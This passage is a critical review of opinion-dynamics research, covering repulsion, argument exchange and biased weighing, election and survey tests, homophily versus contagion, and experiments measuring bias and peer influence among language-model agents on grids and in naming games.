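From the full sequences of guesses, Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian. The standard errors are 13 and 18 percentage points, so the villagers' figure is compatible with zero and the students' with anything from about 15% to 85%. The samples also differed in country, year and education, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

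The close-knit subgroups in the first row can explain lasting disagreement. If each member has more ties inside the subgroup than outside it, and adopts the majority opinion among the people they are tied to, then once the members agree they never change their minds, even if everybody else disagrees. The frozen stripes on a grid in the Glauber model persist for the same reason. This mechanism doesn't explain how two camps could move further apart.

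In *Deriving an Opinion Dynamics Model from Experimental Data*, Carpentras, Maher and colleagues (2022) started with measured opinion changes and derived a rule from them. They found that people with extreme opinions changed much less than people with neutral ones. In a model built on this and two other regularities, opinions that started unpolarised became polarised.

People's reluctance to leave the extremes can contribute to division. Suppose people move at random on a five-point scale. Each month they move to each adjacent point with probability 20%, except that someone at either end moves back with probability only 5%. Even if everybody starts at neutral, about 36% are eventually at each end and 9% at each point between, although nobody has influenced anybody else. But individuals keep crossing from one extreme to the other over the years, and any tendency to compromise would pull them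 inwards. Explaining camps that keep their members and move further apart, even as those members talk to others, requires a stronger mechanism.

### Repulsion

The most direct way to drive camps apart is to let people move away from views they find too distant, or from people they dislike. A simple rule has two agents with opinions x and x′ approach each other if they are close, but if the distance exceeds a threshold,

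x becomes x − μ(x′ − x), and x′ becomes x′ + μ(x′ − x).

With a threshold of 0.5 and μ = 0.1, agents at 0.3 and 0.9 move apart to 0.24 and 0.96. After another meeting they are at 0.17 and 1, the end of the scale. Averaging could not produce this, because it keeps every opinion within the range of the initial opinions.

Early experiments seemed to find repulsion, but many of their results had another possible explanation. Some experiments showed participants an out-group's opposing view along with views from their own group, some of which were more extreme than the participant's. Participants who moved away from the out-group could therefore have been moving towards their own group. Other experiments let a week or more pass, during which everyone's opinion might have drifted.

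Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, designed two studies to avoid these problems. They used issues without a true answer and measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first study, 89 Dutch students saw the opinion of one unidentified person at a time, in 617 exchanges. The further this opinion was from their own, the further the students moved towards it. The fitted curve gives an average move of about 2 points at a distance of 20, 10 points at 50 and 17 points at 80.

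The second study covered 850 exchanges among 100 students. In about half of the exchanges, the researchers tried to induce dislike by revealing, for example, that the partner had betrayed the participant in a game or chosen to send an insulting message. The table shows how participants' opinions shifted after they saw their partner's.

| Shift in opinion | No attempt to induce dislike | Attempt to induce dislike |
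|---|---|---|
| Towards the partner | 35% | 33% |
| None | 58% | 58% |
| Away from the partner | 7% | 9% |

The difference in shifts away was not statistically significant. Persuasive messages did not produce repulsion either. After partners exchanged them, 54% in each column had moved towards the partner and 8% or 9% had moved away.

This is good evidence that distance alone doesn't cause repulsion, but weaker evidence about dislike, because participants didn't, on average, dislike the partners they were meant to dislike. They rated them 57 on a scale where 50 is neutral, compared with 60 for the others. The partners meant to be disliked were students who had lost a round of a game, so they would provoke less dislike than a political enemy.

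The later study *Polarization on Social Media* (2024) tested both attraction and repulsion. According to a May 2026 review by Starnini and colleagues, it found weak evidence for repulsion, and only where strong disagreement coincided with an ideological difference. The review still describes repulsion as far from universal and hard to predict.

Field evidence is also mixed. In a Twitter experiment that Bail and colleagues published in 2018, a bot reshared political content from the other side, and conservatives who saw it could become more extreme. This may reflect repulsion, but the messages also contained arguments, and people who find an opponent's arguments unconvincing may also become more certain of their own views. Comparing participants' positions before and after does not distinguish between these explanations.

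### Arguments among the like-minded

Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence*, showed that camps can move apart although nobody ever moves away from anyone. In their model, an opinion is the balance of the arguments a person has in mind:

opinion = (arguments for − arguments against) / (all arguments in mind).

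Suppose Ann and Ben each know two arguments for a proposal and one against, which gives both an opinion of 1/3. Averaging their opinions would leave them at 1/3. But if each tells the other a new argument in favour, both then know three for and one against, and their opinions rise to 1/2, so two people who already agreed have become more extreme.

In the full model, agents remember a limited number of arguments, forget the one that has gone unmentioned longest, and prefer to talk to others with similar opinions. In one run, 100 agents all began neutral, each with five arguments for and five against. Chance exchanges pushed some slightly to one side and some to the other. Agents then talked mainly to others on their own side, and after 30,000 conversations the population had almost entirely split between the two ends of the scale.

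This result depends on the assumptions that people forget arguments and strongly prefer the company of similar people. If they remembered every argument, they would eventually know all of them and become moderate. To test the effect of the preference, Mäs and Flache ran groups of 20 agents 500 times at each of nine strengths, from 0 to 8. Every group reached consensus at strengths 0 to 2, and only one run in 500 ended in two opposed camps at strength 3. Splits became more common at higher strengths. When the preference is moderate, occasional conversations between the camps are enough to undo a split, because a single counterargument can spread within a camp.

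Mäs and Flache tested the mechanism with 96 participants in groups of eight, who discussed where to build a leisure centre between two towns. Each participant received three arguments, two for one town and one for the other. Each participant met three people with the same leaning, one at a time, and then four with the opposite leaning. Some groups exchanged only their opinions, some only arguments and some both. Mäs and Flache measured polarisation as the standard deviation of the distances between pairs of participants.

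| What participants exchanged | Change per meeting, same leaning | Change per meeting, opposite leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions only | −0.2, not significant | −1.0 |
| Arguments only | +1.7 | −2.8 |
| Both | +1.9 | −2.7 |

When participants met people on their own side, opinions moved apart in groups that exchanged arguments but not in groups that exchanged only opinions. When participants met people from the opposite side, opinions moved closer together in all three kinds of group, whereas a repulsion model predicts that they would move apart.

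The design favoured the theory because participants with the same leaning all had the same opposing argument, so any new argument they heard from one another supported their own side. The experiment therefore shows how one-sided arguments affect people, but it did not measure how one-sided ordinary conversations are. Only four groups remained in each condition after Mäs and Flache excluded six in which the initial arguments had not produced the intended leanings. Since the topic was invented, participants also had no reason to resist the other side's arguments.

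An experiment in the United Kingdom, published in 2024 by Hobolt and colleagues, comes closer to real politics. According to Starnini and colleagues, participants from a representative sample discussed immigration policy on Zoom in like-minded or ideologically mixed groups. Opinions became more extreme and dislike of the other side grew after like-minded discussions, whereas dislike fell after mixed ones. Both results fit argument exchange better than repulsion, although people in the like-minded groups may also have adjusted to what they thought the others wanted to hear.

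Trials on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election are less favourable. In one, researchers reduced how much participants saw from politically similar sources for three months. This should have weakened one-sided exchange, but they found no reduction in polarised attitudes. Researchers also found no reduction in a trial that removed reshared content. These results count against the idea that feeds were sustaining polarisation from week to week. They do not refute the argument model, which predicts little change if people's preference for similar company stays above the critical strength, or if people have already heard most of the arguments. Meta also had special measures against misinformation in place at the time, so the platforms were not operating as usual.

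### Biased weighing of evidence

Argument exchange needs selective company. If people weigh arguments selectively, camps can move apart even when both read the same news. Suppose a person with opinion x, between −1 and +1, reads equal numbers of arguments for and against, and accepts an argument in favour with probability

½[1 + tanh(γx)]

and one against with the remaining probability. The strength of the bias is γ. If the new opinion is the balance of the accepted arguments, then on average

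new opinion = tanh(γx).

This is the mean-field equation of the Glauber model without its bias term, with the person's own opinion in place of the group's. The critical value of γ is again 1. With γ = 0.8, repeated reading brings everybody back to neutral. With γ = 1.5, a person who starts at +0.1 moves to 0.15, then 0.22, and eventually to 0.86, and one who starts at −0.1 ends at −0.86. The two have read identical material and never met. In this version, a preference for congenial arguments therefore explains polarisation only if it is strong enough.

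Psychologists have long known that people are biased towards evidence that agrees with them. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one supporting each side. Each group found the study that agreed with it more convincing, and said that its views had become stronger. But people's own reports of how their views have changed are less reliable than measurements taken before and after.

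*Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022) connects such measurements to group behaviour. Earlier work had used a survey experiment to calibrate a model of how people with different opinions respond to arguments. The 2022 paper adds a source of balanced information to the simulated population, to separate the effect of peers from other influences, and compares the model's opinion distributions with those in the survey data. It reports that the extended model solidly links individual responses to the overall distribution. This evidence is stronger than a plausible story because experimental data constrain the rule for individuals. However, the test still compares distributions, and other rules can produce similar ones.

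Biased weighing and argument exchange may also work together. Mäs and Flache suggest that people who disregard opposing arguments will also hesitate to pass them on to like-minded friends. Those friends would then hear a more one-sided selection, so camps could form with a weaker preference for similar people than Mäs and Flache's model requires.

### What a decisive experiment would measure

The three mechanisms differ most clearly in situations that experimenters can create.

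| Situation | Repulsion | Argument exchange | Biased weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two like-minded people exchange arguments | they move closer | both can become more extreme | both can become more extreme |
| Two strongly opposed people exchange arguments | they move apart | they move closer | each may keep or harden their view |
| One person reads balanced arguments alone | no effect | they become more moderate | they become more extreme if the bias is strong |

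Mäs and Flache propose that future experiments vary the order of contact. If people meet like-minded others before opponents, repulsion predicts convergence followed by division, while argument exchange predicts division followed by convergence. Their own experiment used only this order, with an invented topic. Trying both orders with committed partisans and an issue such as immigration would be a much harder test.

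Such an experiment should measure the whole response curve, the average shift at every distance between the two opinions, separately for liked and disliked sources and for arguments and bare opinions. This takes far more data than researchers have collected. In the first study by Takács and colleagues, individual shifts varied around the fitted curve by about 13 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average repulsion of one point at a single distance, a researcher would therefore need about 1,250 exchanges at that distance, twice as many as the study had at all distances combined.

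It also needs a control group that answers twice without seeing anyone's opinion. People's answers vary from one occasion to the next, and someone whose first answer was unusually extreme tends to give a more typical one the second time. That looks like movement towards a distant source even if the source had no influence, and it could hide a small repulsion. This random variation also makes it impossible to tell whether the 7% to 9% who moved away in the second study were repelled or merely answered differently. If the same people moved away from opponents on several occasions, they would be a real minority with a different update rule, which an average curve would not show.

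Influence may fade with repeated contact. Takács and colleagues found that opinions shifted much less after the second message than after the first, whereas most models keep the weight people give to others' opinions fixed. Whether people ever agree can depend on how fast these weights shrink, as Hegselmann and Krause showed with an example comparing weights of 1/t and 1/t². The two could be hard to tell apart in round two of a noisy experiment, when they are 0.5 and 0.25, but by round ten they differ tenfold, at 0.1 and 0.01.

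## Whether elections and surveys can tell the models apart

Researchers have also tested update rules against elections and repeated surveys, which cover whole countries over decades, whereas experiments follow a few people for a short time. In most of these tests, they check whether a model reproduces a pattern in a population, such as how much vote shares vary from place to place. But quite different rules can produce the same pattern, which makes it hard to tell the models apart.

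### County votes and commuting

*Is the Voter Model a model for voters?* (Fernández-Gracia, Suchecki and colleagues, 2013) is one of the most detailed attempts. It starts from two regularities in US presidential elections between 1980 and 2012. A party's county vote shares roughly followed a bell curve, whose standard deviation stayed near 11 percentage points even as the national average changed. Nearby counties also voted alike, and the correlation fell with the logarithm of distance, by about the same amount for each doubling.

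In their model, agents live in one county and may work in another, in numbers taken from the census. Each agent copies someone from home half the time and someone from work the other half, a split based on a survey of how Americans spend their day. The model also has noise, which moves everyone with the same home and work counties together, as local news might. In the noisy voter model, by contrast, agents change their minds independently.

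Fernández-Gracia and colleagues fitted two parameters, setting the noise strength to match the 11-point spread and the number of update rounds between elections to ten to match how far a county's share drifts over the years. Starting from the 2000 results, the model kept the bell curve steady and reproduced the logarithmic fall in correlation, which they had not used in the fitting. It did so for congressional districts and states as well as counties. When they removed long-distance commuting from the network, the correlations matched less well, which is some evidence that the links between counties matter.

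They also used the 2000 results to predict how far each county would deviate from the national average in 2004. For 80% of counties, the predicted deviation was between 0.6 and 1.5 times the real one, and for congressional districts the range was 0.9 to 1.1. However, a county's politics seldom change much in four years, so assuming that every county would repeat its 2000 deviation might have worked as well. The article does not report how accurate that assumption would have been. The model also does not predict the national average, so it cannot forecast who wins.

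### Beliefs in a dormitory and an online panel

Galesic and Stein (2017), in *Statistical Physics Models of Belief Dynamics*, tested rules against individuals' survey answers. Their first dataset covers 80 students and tutors in a dormitory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who answered repeated surveys about politics, diet and exercise from September 2008. Their phones recorded who came within ten metres of whom. The second dataset covers 94 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They answered four surveys, two weeks apart, around the first presidential primary of 2016, and reported what up to three acquaintances thought about each issue.

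In the models, each agent weighs its own predisposition, such as its political orientation, against a social signal. The signal comes from a random contact, the majority of a few contacts, or a particular person, such as a close friend or someone the agent considers an expert. Galesic and Stein used the first two dormitory surveys to fit how often people update and how much weight they give to others, then predicted the later surveys. They reused the average dormitory values for the online panel. The table gives the typical error of predictions made on a scale from −1 to +1, so an error of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

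| Question | Random contact | Majority | Friend or expert | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormitory: whether to vote | 1.13 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.32 |
| Dormitory: preferred candidate | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.16 |
| Dormitory: fruit and vegetables | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Dormitory: sport | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 1.01 |
| Online: gun laws | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Online: terrorism | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
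| Online: vaccination | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 1.07 |

Galesic and Stein conclude that simple spin models have predictive value, and that rules in which people follow a majority or an expert generally describe them better than a rule in which they copy a random contact. They also found that the group's overall trend looked much the same under every rule. Only individuals' answers distinguished the rules, and they hardly did so for the preferred candidate.

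Random answers are an easy baseline to beat. The fitted values imply that only 6% to 21% of the dormitory's residents reconsidered between surveys, so the models mostly predict that people will repeat their earlier answers. Comparing the models with a forecast of no change would show how much the social signal adds, but the tables don't include that forecast. In the online panel, the gap between rules was largest on vaccination. Galesic and Stein suggest that people follow their doctors, but the gap could also arise because participants themselves reported what their chosen expert thought and may have assumed that someone they respect agrees with them.

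### Copying or local bias

Braha and de Aguiar (2016), in *Voting Contagion*, fitted a voter model with stubborn agents to US county results from 1920 to 2012. The stubborn agents represent outside influences such as party loyalty and the news media. When there are fewer of them, copying can move a county further from the average. A large county needs about ten stubborn agents on each side to produce a spread of 11 points around an even split. The model predicts that county results within a state form a bell curve in each election, and a standard test found no significant departure from that curve in 95% of the state-election pairs.

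This model and the commuting model explain the same spread in opposite ways. In Braha and de Aguiar's model, counties differ because people copy one another within each county. In the model of Fernández-Gracia and colleagues, copying across county lines makes counties more alike, and the shared noise keeps them different. A good match to the bell curve therefore does not show whether copying creates or reduces the differences between counties.

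The differences could also arise without any copying. Suppose each county has four ordinary voters. In the copying model, each county also has two stubborn agents who don't vote, one on each side, and in the long run every result from zero to four yes votes is equally likely. Now suppose nobody influences anybody, but local jobs or religion make yes more attractive in some counties than in others. Each county has its own p, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each voter there independently says yes with probability p. The probability of exactly two yes votes is 6p²(1 − p)², and its average over all values of p is 6 × 1/30 = 1/5. The other four results have the same average, so all five are again equally likely.

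| Yes votes out of four | Copying | Independent voters with local bias | Independent voters, p = ½ everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 38% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 6% |

Two voters from the same county agree two thirds of the time under either copying or local bias, compared with half the time if neither is at work. Researchers could not distinguish the two explanations even with a list of how each person voted. This does not depend on the small numbers, because Braha and de Aguiar's formula for the number of votes is the beta-binomial distribution, which independent voters also produce exactly if local biases follow a suitable beta distribution.

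Braha and de Aguiar nevertheless treat the extra variation as a measure of peer influence. They infer the number of stubborn agents from the spread of vote shares, and their index of social influence is roughly the average number of voters per county divided by the number of stubborn agents. The index rose from 1920 to 2012, especially after 1984, and they conclude that voters increasingly influence one another. But it would also have risen if like-minded people had increasingly settled in the same counties. It also rises with the number of voters, even if the spread of vote shares stays the same. About 27 million Americans voted for president in 1920 and 129 million in 2012, while the number of counties hardly changed, so the growth in voters alone could have raised the index nearly fivefold.

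Repeated elections remove some of the ambiguity. *A voter model on networks and multivariate beta distribution* (2018) follows 3,105 counties through ten elections and estimates each county's long-run vote share. If voters chose independently, the vote share in an evenly divided county with 10,000 voters would fluctuate around its long-run level by only about half a percentage point. Lasting local differences cannot explain larger fluctuations, but temporary changes, such as a factory closing between two elections, can.

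The spatial pattern also has more than one explanation. *Spatial correlations in vote statistics* (2010) explains regularities in French elections with a "cultural field", meaning local attitudes that spread gradually from place to place. Fernández-Gracia and colleagues note that their rule leads to the same kind of noisy diffusion equation on a large scale. The logarithmic fall in correlation is therefore evidence that something spreads between places, but it does not show that individual voters copy one another.

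Some regularities in election results can be predicted without any information about social influence. *Universal Statistics of Competition in Democratic Elections* (2024) derives the distribution of winning margins from turnout alone, using a model with no fitted parameters. Departures from this pattern may help detect fraud, but the pattern is weak evidence of how voters make up their minds.

### Influence or similarity

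Even with data on who knows whom, resemblance between contacts is not enough to show that they copy each other, because it can have other causes. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate this with the old question of whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. If Ian jumps after Joey does, Joey's example may have inspired him. But they may also have become friends because both love thrills, or both may be standing on a bridge that is about to collapse.

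Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. The relevant similarity may be unrecorded. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives a hypothetical example in which two students become friends because both have recently been injured. The injuries also change both students' weight, so it looks as if weight gain spread from one to the other.

The economist Charles Manski asked in 1993 whether data can reveal how much people's behaviour depends on the average behaviour of their group. Shalizi and Thomas summarise his answer as generally no, without strong assumptions. They extended the argument to influence between individual contacts, where the problem can arise even when the timing of behaviour is known. Suppose an unrecorded love of thrills affects both whom people befriend and what they do. If Joey and Ian are friends, Joey's behaviour last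 month is a clue to Ian's love of thrills as well as his own. It therefore helps to predict what Ian will do next month, even if neither has any effect on the other. Accounting for Ian's own past behaviour does not remove the problem, because that behaviour only partly reveals his love of thrills.

The direction of friendship does not reliably reveal influence either. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than Ian influences Joey. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used this asymmetry in 2007 to argue that obesity spreads between friends. Shalizi and Thomas ran 5,000 simulations of 400 people who had no influence on one another. In about 77% of the runs, the estimates still differed in the direction that real influence would produce, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

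Copying can also be mistaken for the effect of a personal trait. In another of their simulations, people of two social types mostly befriended their own type, started with opinions set by coin toss and then copied their friends. After 3,000 updates, one opinion was associated with one type, though type had no effect on opinion. The association also reversed during a single run. A survey taken at the right moment would have seemed to show that social position explains what people think.

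The same doubt applies to the dormitory data. When Galesic and Stein used the contacts recorded by phones, the majority rule's error on whether people would vote was 0.90, compared with 1.14 when they linked everybody to everybody. The error could be lower because students influence the people they spend time with, or because they spend time with people like themselves.

### Survey scales are not rulers

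Votes can be counted, but most survey answers have no natural unit. A five-point question shows that "strongly agree" is beyond "somewhat agree", but not how far beyond. Models of compromise depend on these distances because their agents average opinions and compare differences with a confidence bound. Carpentras and Quayle (2023), in *The psychometric house-of-mirrors*, compare such a scale to an elastic ruler, whose marks stay in order while the spaces between them change.

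Coding the same survey answers differently can change a model's prediction from consensus to division. Suppose three people answer "strongly disagree", "neutral" and "strongly agree", and a researcher codes these as 0, 0.5 and 1. Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule with a confidence bound of 0.5, they move to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and then all agree on 0.5. If the researcher codes "neutral" as 0.4 instead, the neutral person and the one at 1 are too far apart to influence each other. The first two people settle at 0.2 and the third stays at 1.

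Carpentras and Quayle demonstrated the problem with a survey of more than 140,000 people that included five questions on trust in science. They made one score from the first three questions and another from the last three. A 10 on the first score corresponded on average to about 7 on the second. They then ran models starting from each score, and the final averages differed by up to 26% of the scale under the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule and 30% under a variant of the Hegselmann–Krause rule. In some countries, the Deffuant–Weisbuch model predicted a favourable view of science with one score and an unfavourable view with the other.

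These percentages partly reflect a change of units. The Deffuant–Weisbuch rule never changes a group's average, so if two runs end with different averages, they also started with different averages. In one of Carpentras and Quayle's simulations, opinions begin evenly spread from 0 to 1, and squaring every value lowers the average from 0.50 to 0.33, which they count as an error of 17%. But 0.33 on the squared scale corresponds to 0.58 on the original scale, where the two predictions differ by only 8 points.

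Their run of the Hegselmann–Krause model on the science data is stronger evidence. The main camp formed near 6 with both scores, but the smaller camp formed below it, at 3, with one score and above it, at 10, with the other. Relabelling the answers while keeping them in order could not turn one result into the other.

Even a correct model may forecast poorly because of the survey's answer scale. Carpentras and Quayle simulated a population that followed the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule exactly, then distorted the record of its opinions. When they started the same model from the distorted record, it failed to reproduce what came next. They suggest estimating the spacing between survey answers along with the model's other parameters, but the extra parameters would also make it easier for a wrong model to fit the data.

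### Following people, changing what they see and forecasting

Records of the same people over time contain much more information than a series of totals. *Learning Opinion Dynamics From Social Traces* (2020) tests how well such records distinguish four versions of an opinion model. The study generated eight artificial records with each version and calculated how probable each record was under all four. Almost every record was most probable under the version that produced it. However, real people may not follow any of the four versions, and even a correct model's parameters can be hard to estimate. *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (2025) reports that, with enough data, a standard method recovers the confidence bound of the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, but that its estimate of how far agents move towards each other remains biased.

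Researchers need to intervene to separate influence from similarity. In the example with four voters per county, suppose they made one randomly chosen voter in each county vote yes permanently. On average, the other three would eventually vote yes two thirds of the time under copying, but would still vote yes half the time under local bias.

Starnini and colleagues describe a real experiment of this kind, which Mønsted and co-workers published in 2017. They used automated Twitter accounts to control how many sources exposed each user to a hashtag. Adoption of the hashtag fit a threshold rule better than a rule in which every exposure had an independent effect. The experiment could therefore detect influence and compare two forms of it, but repeating a hashtag is a much smaller step than changing one's vote.

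Predicting new data is a harder test of a model than reproducing the data it was fitted to. Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, fitted four models to earlier rounds of the European Social Survey and used them to predict later ones. The models were the two bounded-confidence rules, a rule derived from experimental data, and a model by Peter Duggins that includes conformity and intolerance of different views. They chose six questions on which answers had changed noticeably, including attitudes to immigration in the United Kingdom and religious belief in Portugal. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than assuming no change scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

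On artificial data from three of the models, the method usually recovered the behaviour that produced the data. On the real surveys, scores clustered around 0, and no model consistently beat the forecast of no change. The fitting procedure tended to set the confidence bound or the number of conversations close to zero, so the model also predicted no change.

This is good evidence against using these models to forecast national opinion, but weaker evidence against the rules as descriptions of how people influence one another. Each round of the survey covers different people, and the models leave out news, recessions and wars. The Deffuant–Weisbuch rule keeps the average opinion fixed, so it could not have predicted a general shift. The score also penalises models with a lot of randomness. Even when Duggins's model had generated the data, 72% of reruns with the correct parameters did worse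 than assuming no change.

*Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues, 2026) followed the same Twitter users over time on a known network. It simulated each user with the language model Mistral-7B, using a profile drawn from the user's activity, and predicted opinions in periods set aside for testing. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average error was 0.150 for discussions of COVID-19 and 0.121 for the 2020 US election. Both errors were less than half those of the best classical model. The classical models tested included DeGroot's averaging and bounded confidence.

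The study by Berjawi and colleagues is better evidence about prediction than about influence. They measured opinion by how positive or negative a tweet sounded, but an angry tweet may be written in support of a cause. When they removed parts of the system one at a time, users' profiles mattered more than what users had seen from others, so much of the accuracy may come from knowing who the user is. They did not change what users saw, so the study cannot separate influence from similarity. Mistral-7B dates from 2023, so its training text may also have covered both events. Forecasts registered before an election would avoid this last problem.

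## Whether AI agents agree through influence or shared bias

If a hundred copies of one language model all answer yes, they may have followed one another, or each may have given the answer it would have given alone. The size of the majority doesn't distinguish the two cases. Agents that ignore one another and each say yes 95% of the time have a mean opinion of 0.9, and fully connected Glauber agents with no bias and a conformity strength of 1.64 can reach the same mean. Influence between friends is hard to measure because friends are similar, and copies of one model are even more similar.

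A researcher can, however, change what an agent sees while keeping the agent the same. A bias towards yes makes the agent more likely to answer yes whatever its neighbours say, while influence makes that likelihood depend on what they say.

### Measuring bias and influence on a grid

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, used this difference to separate the two. Copies of one model occupied a square grid with joined edges, and each saw only its four nearest neighbours. The method has four steps:

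1. The program picks an agent at random, lists its neighbours' states as yes or no, and asks the model which state it would like to have. The reply becomes the agent's new state.
2. In half the runs, the program swaps the two words, so that the state it records as +1 appears in the prompt as "no". If the model had no preference between the words, both halves would behave alike.
3. For each update, the program records the reply and k, the sum of the neighbours' states. With yes as +1 and no as −1, k is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4.
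4. A logistic fit estimates the bias h and the influence J of each neighbour.

The fitted formula is

logit P(yes) = 2(h + Jk),

where logit P is the logarithm of the odds, ln[P/(1 − P)]. This is the Glauber rule in another form, except that h and J now include the factor β. If J is 0, the neighbours make no difference. If h is 0, the model has no preference between the words.

De Nobili made about a billion queries to three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4-mini, which have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters. For Llama at the lowest sampling temperature, the bias h was about 2.8 and the neighbour influence J was about 0.35. When all four neighbours say no, k is −4 and the log-odds are 2(2.8 − 1.4) = 2.8, so the agent still says yes about 94% of the time. The table compares this agent with one that has the same J but no bias.

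| Neighbours at yes | Log-odds of yes | Llama says yes | Same J, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 94% | 6% |
| 1 | 4.2 | 98.5% | 20% |
| 2 | 5.6 | 99.6% | 50% |
| 3 | 7.0 | 99.9% | 80% |
| 4 | 8.4 | 99.98% | 94% |

Llama does respond to its neighbours. Without the bias, the same J would make it follow four unanimous neighbours 94% of the time. But about 99.6% of the agents would answer yes even if they could not see one another, and influence raises this only to 99.98%. In a fully connected group with the same total influence from others, a majority for no could last only if the bias were about 18 times weaker.

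The 94% comes from the fitted line. Once nearly everyone says yes, an agent rarely has four neighbours who say no. For Mistral, such cases were so rare that De Nobili had to combine data from nearby temperatures. Showing the model each combination of neighbours a fixed number of times would give a more reliable estimate.

Bias outweighed influence in the other two models as well. Phi-4-mini had a J of about 0 at every temperature. Mistral had an h of about 1.3 at a sampling temperature of 0.4 and a J between 0.1 and 0.2, with a large uncertainty. De Nobili calls the result "consensus by shared preference".

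This is strong evidence about these prompts, but weaker evidence about how readily the models conform in general. De Marzo and colleagues had switched to neutral letters because models strongly preferred "Yes" to "No". De Nobili also reports that changing the prompt could dramatically alter the balance between h and J. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, the options were again yes and no, but the prompt contained a question about green energy, the agent's previous answer, and the percentage of peers who disagreed. Peers had a strong influence in that setup. GPT-4o-mini could switch when only a minority of peers disagreed with it, while Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70% did.

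### An exponent that matched by coincidence

One of the three models seemed at first to behave like a magnet. Near a phase transition, a group's mean opinion fluctuates strongly, and physicists measure the fluctuations with a quantity called susceptibility. De Nobili calculated it as

χ = (N/T) × (average of m² − square of the average of |m|),

where T is the sampling temperature and |m| is the size of the majority, whichever side it is on. On an Ising grid L agents wide, the peak of χ grows as L to the power 1.75. The measured powers were 1.02 for Llama, 1.75 for Phi-4-mini and 2.01 for Mistral.

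The Ising exponent arises because patches of agreement grow until they are as wide as the grid. That growth requires neighbours to influence one another, and Phi-4-mini's agents practically ignored theirs. De Nobili therefore treats the match as a coincidence. Phi-4-mini's bias fell from about 2.7 to nearly 0 over a narrow range of temperatures, which produced a sharp peak in χ. The grids were only 10 to 24 agents wide, and the peak's growth over that small range of widths happened to resemble the Ising law. The uncertainty of ±0.13 would also have allowed an exponent of 1.65 or 1.85.

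Combining runs with different majorities can also produce a high exponent. If agents are independent and all runs have the same average, the variance of m shrinks as 1/N, so χ doesn't grow with the grid and the exponent is 0. If the averages differ between runs, part of the variance doesn't shrink as N grows, and χ grows in proportion to N, or L². Near Mistral's peak, |m| was about 1 in the runs with one labelling and 0.5 in those with the words swapped, which gives a variance of 0.0625. On a grid of 35 by 35 with T = 1.1, this variance alone makes χ about 70, close to the measured peak of about 80. Smaller differences between runs, mixed with ordinary fluctuations, could give an exponent anywhere between 0 and 2.

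### Why sampling temperature is not 1/β

A language model gives each possible next word a score, and the program divides the scores by the sampling temperature T before turning them into probabilities. If yes scores higher than no by z, and no other word is possible, then

P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)).

Lowering the sampling temperature T, which resembles 1/β in the Glauber rule, magnifies every difference in score, whether it comes from an agent's neighbours or from the model's own preference. Suppose ten agents cannot see one another and each says yes 60% of the time at T = 1. At T = 0.1, each says yes 98% of the time. The probability that all ten say yes rises from 0.6% to 84%, although no agent has influenced another.

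Agreement at low temperature does not by itself show that agents influenced one another. In Okawa's debates, however, the agents first decided alone, and their preference for American shares grew after they read one another's responses, so influence probably contributed.

Randomness also enters through the prompt. De Marzo and colleagues measured practically the same curve at sampling temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1, although β would have changed fivefold if T were 1/β. A likely reason is that their program gave the agents random names and shuffled the list before every query. At a very low temperature, the model gives nearly the same answer each time to the same prompt, but a different order can lead to a different answer. If 69% of the orders lead it to side with a 60% majority, the researcher will measure 69% however low the temperature is. The order of the list then has the same role as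 private reasons in the economic version of the Glauber rule.

De Nobili's results for Mistral don't fit the simple formula either. If bias fell in proportion to 1/T, an h of 1.3 at T = 0.4 would fall to 0.16 at T = 3.2, and independent agents would say yes 58% of the time. Mistral's groups were still almost unanimous at that temperature.

*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) shows that raising the temperature can even speed up agreement. In the naming game, agents try to settle on a common word for something. Each agent keeps a list of words it has used or heard, and a speaker proposes a word from its list. In the original game, the listener accepts the word if it is already on the listener's list, and both agents then delete all their other words. Otherwise, the listener adds the new word to its list. In the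 paper's experiment, which used groups of 150 agents, a language model decides whether to accept the word.

| Model | Accepts a word on its list, T = 0.05 | Accepts a word on its list, T = 2 | Accepts an unlisted word | Effect of a higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 100% | 55% | up to about 50% early on at T = 2 | slower agreement |
| Mistral 7B | about 100% | about 100% | under about 15%, soon falling to 0 | little effect |
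| Phi-3 14B | 75% | 30% | 3–5% at T = 2 | faster agreement |

At a temperature of 0.05, Phi-3 agents accumulated about 34 words each and had not agreed after 175,000 interactions. At a temperature of 2, their lists stayed below about four words on average and shrank to one within roughly 10,000 interactions. The agents accepted listed words less often at the higher temperature, but they had far fewer words to eliminate.

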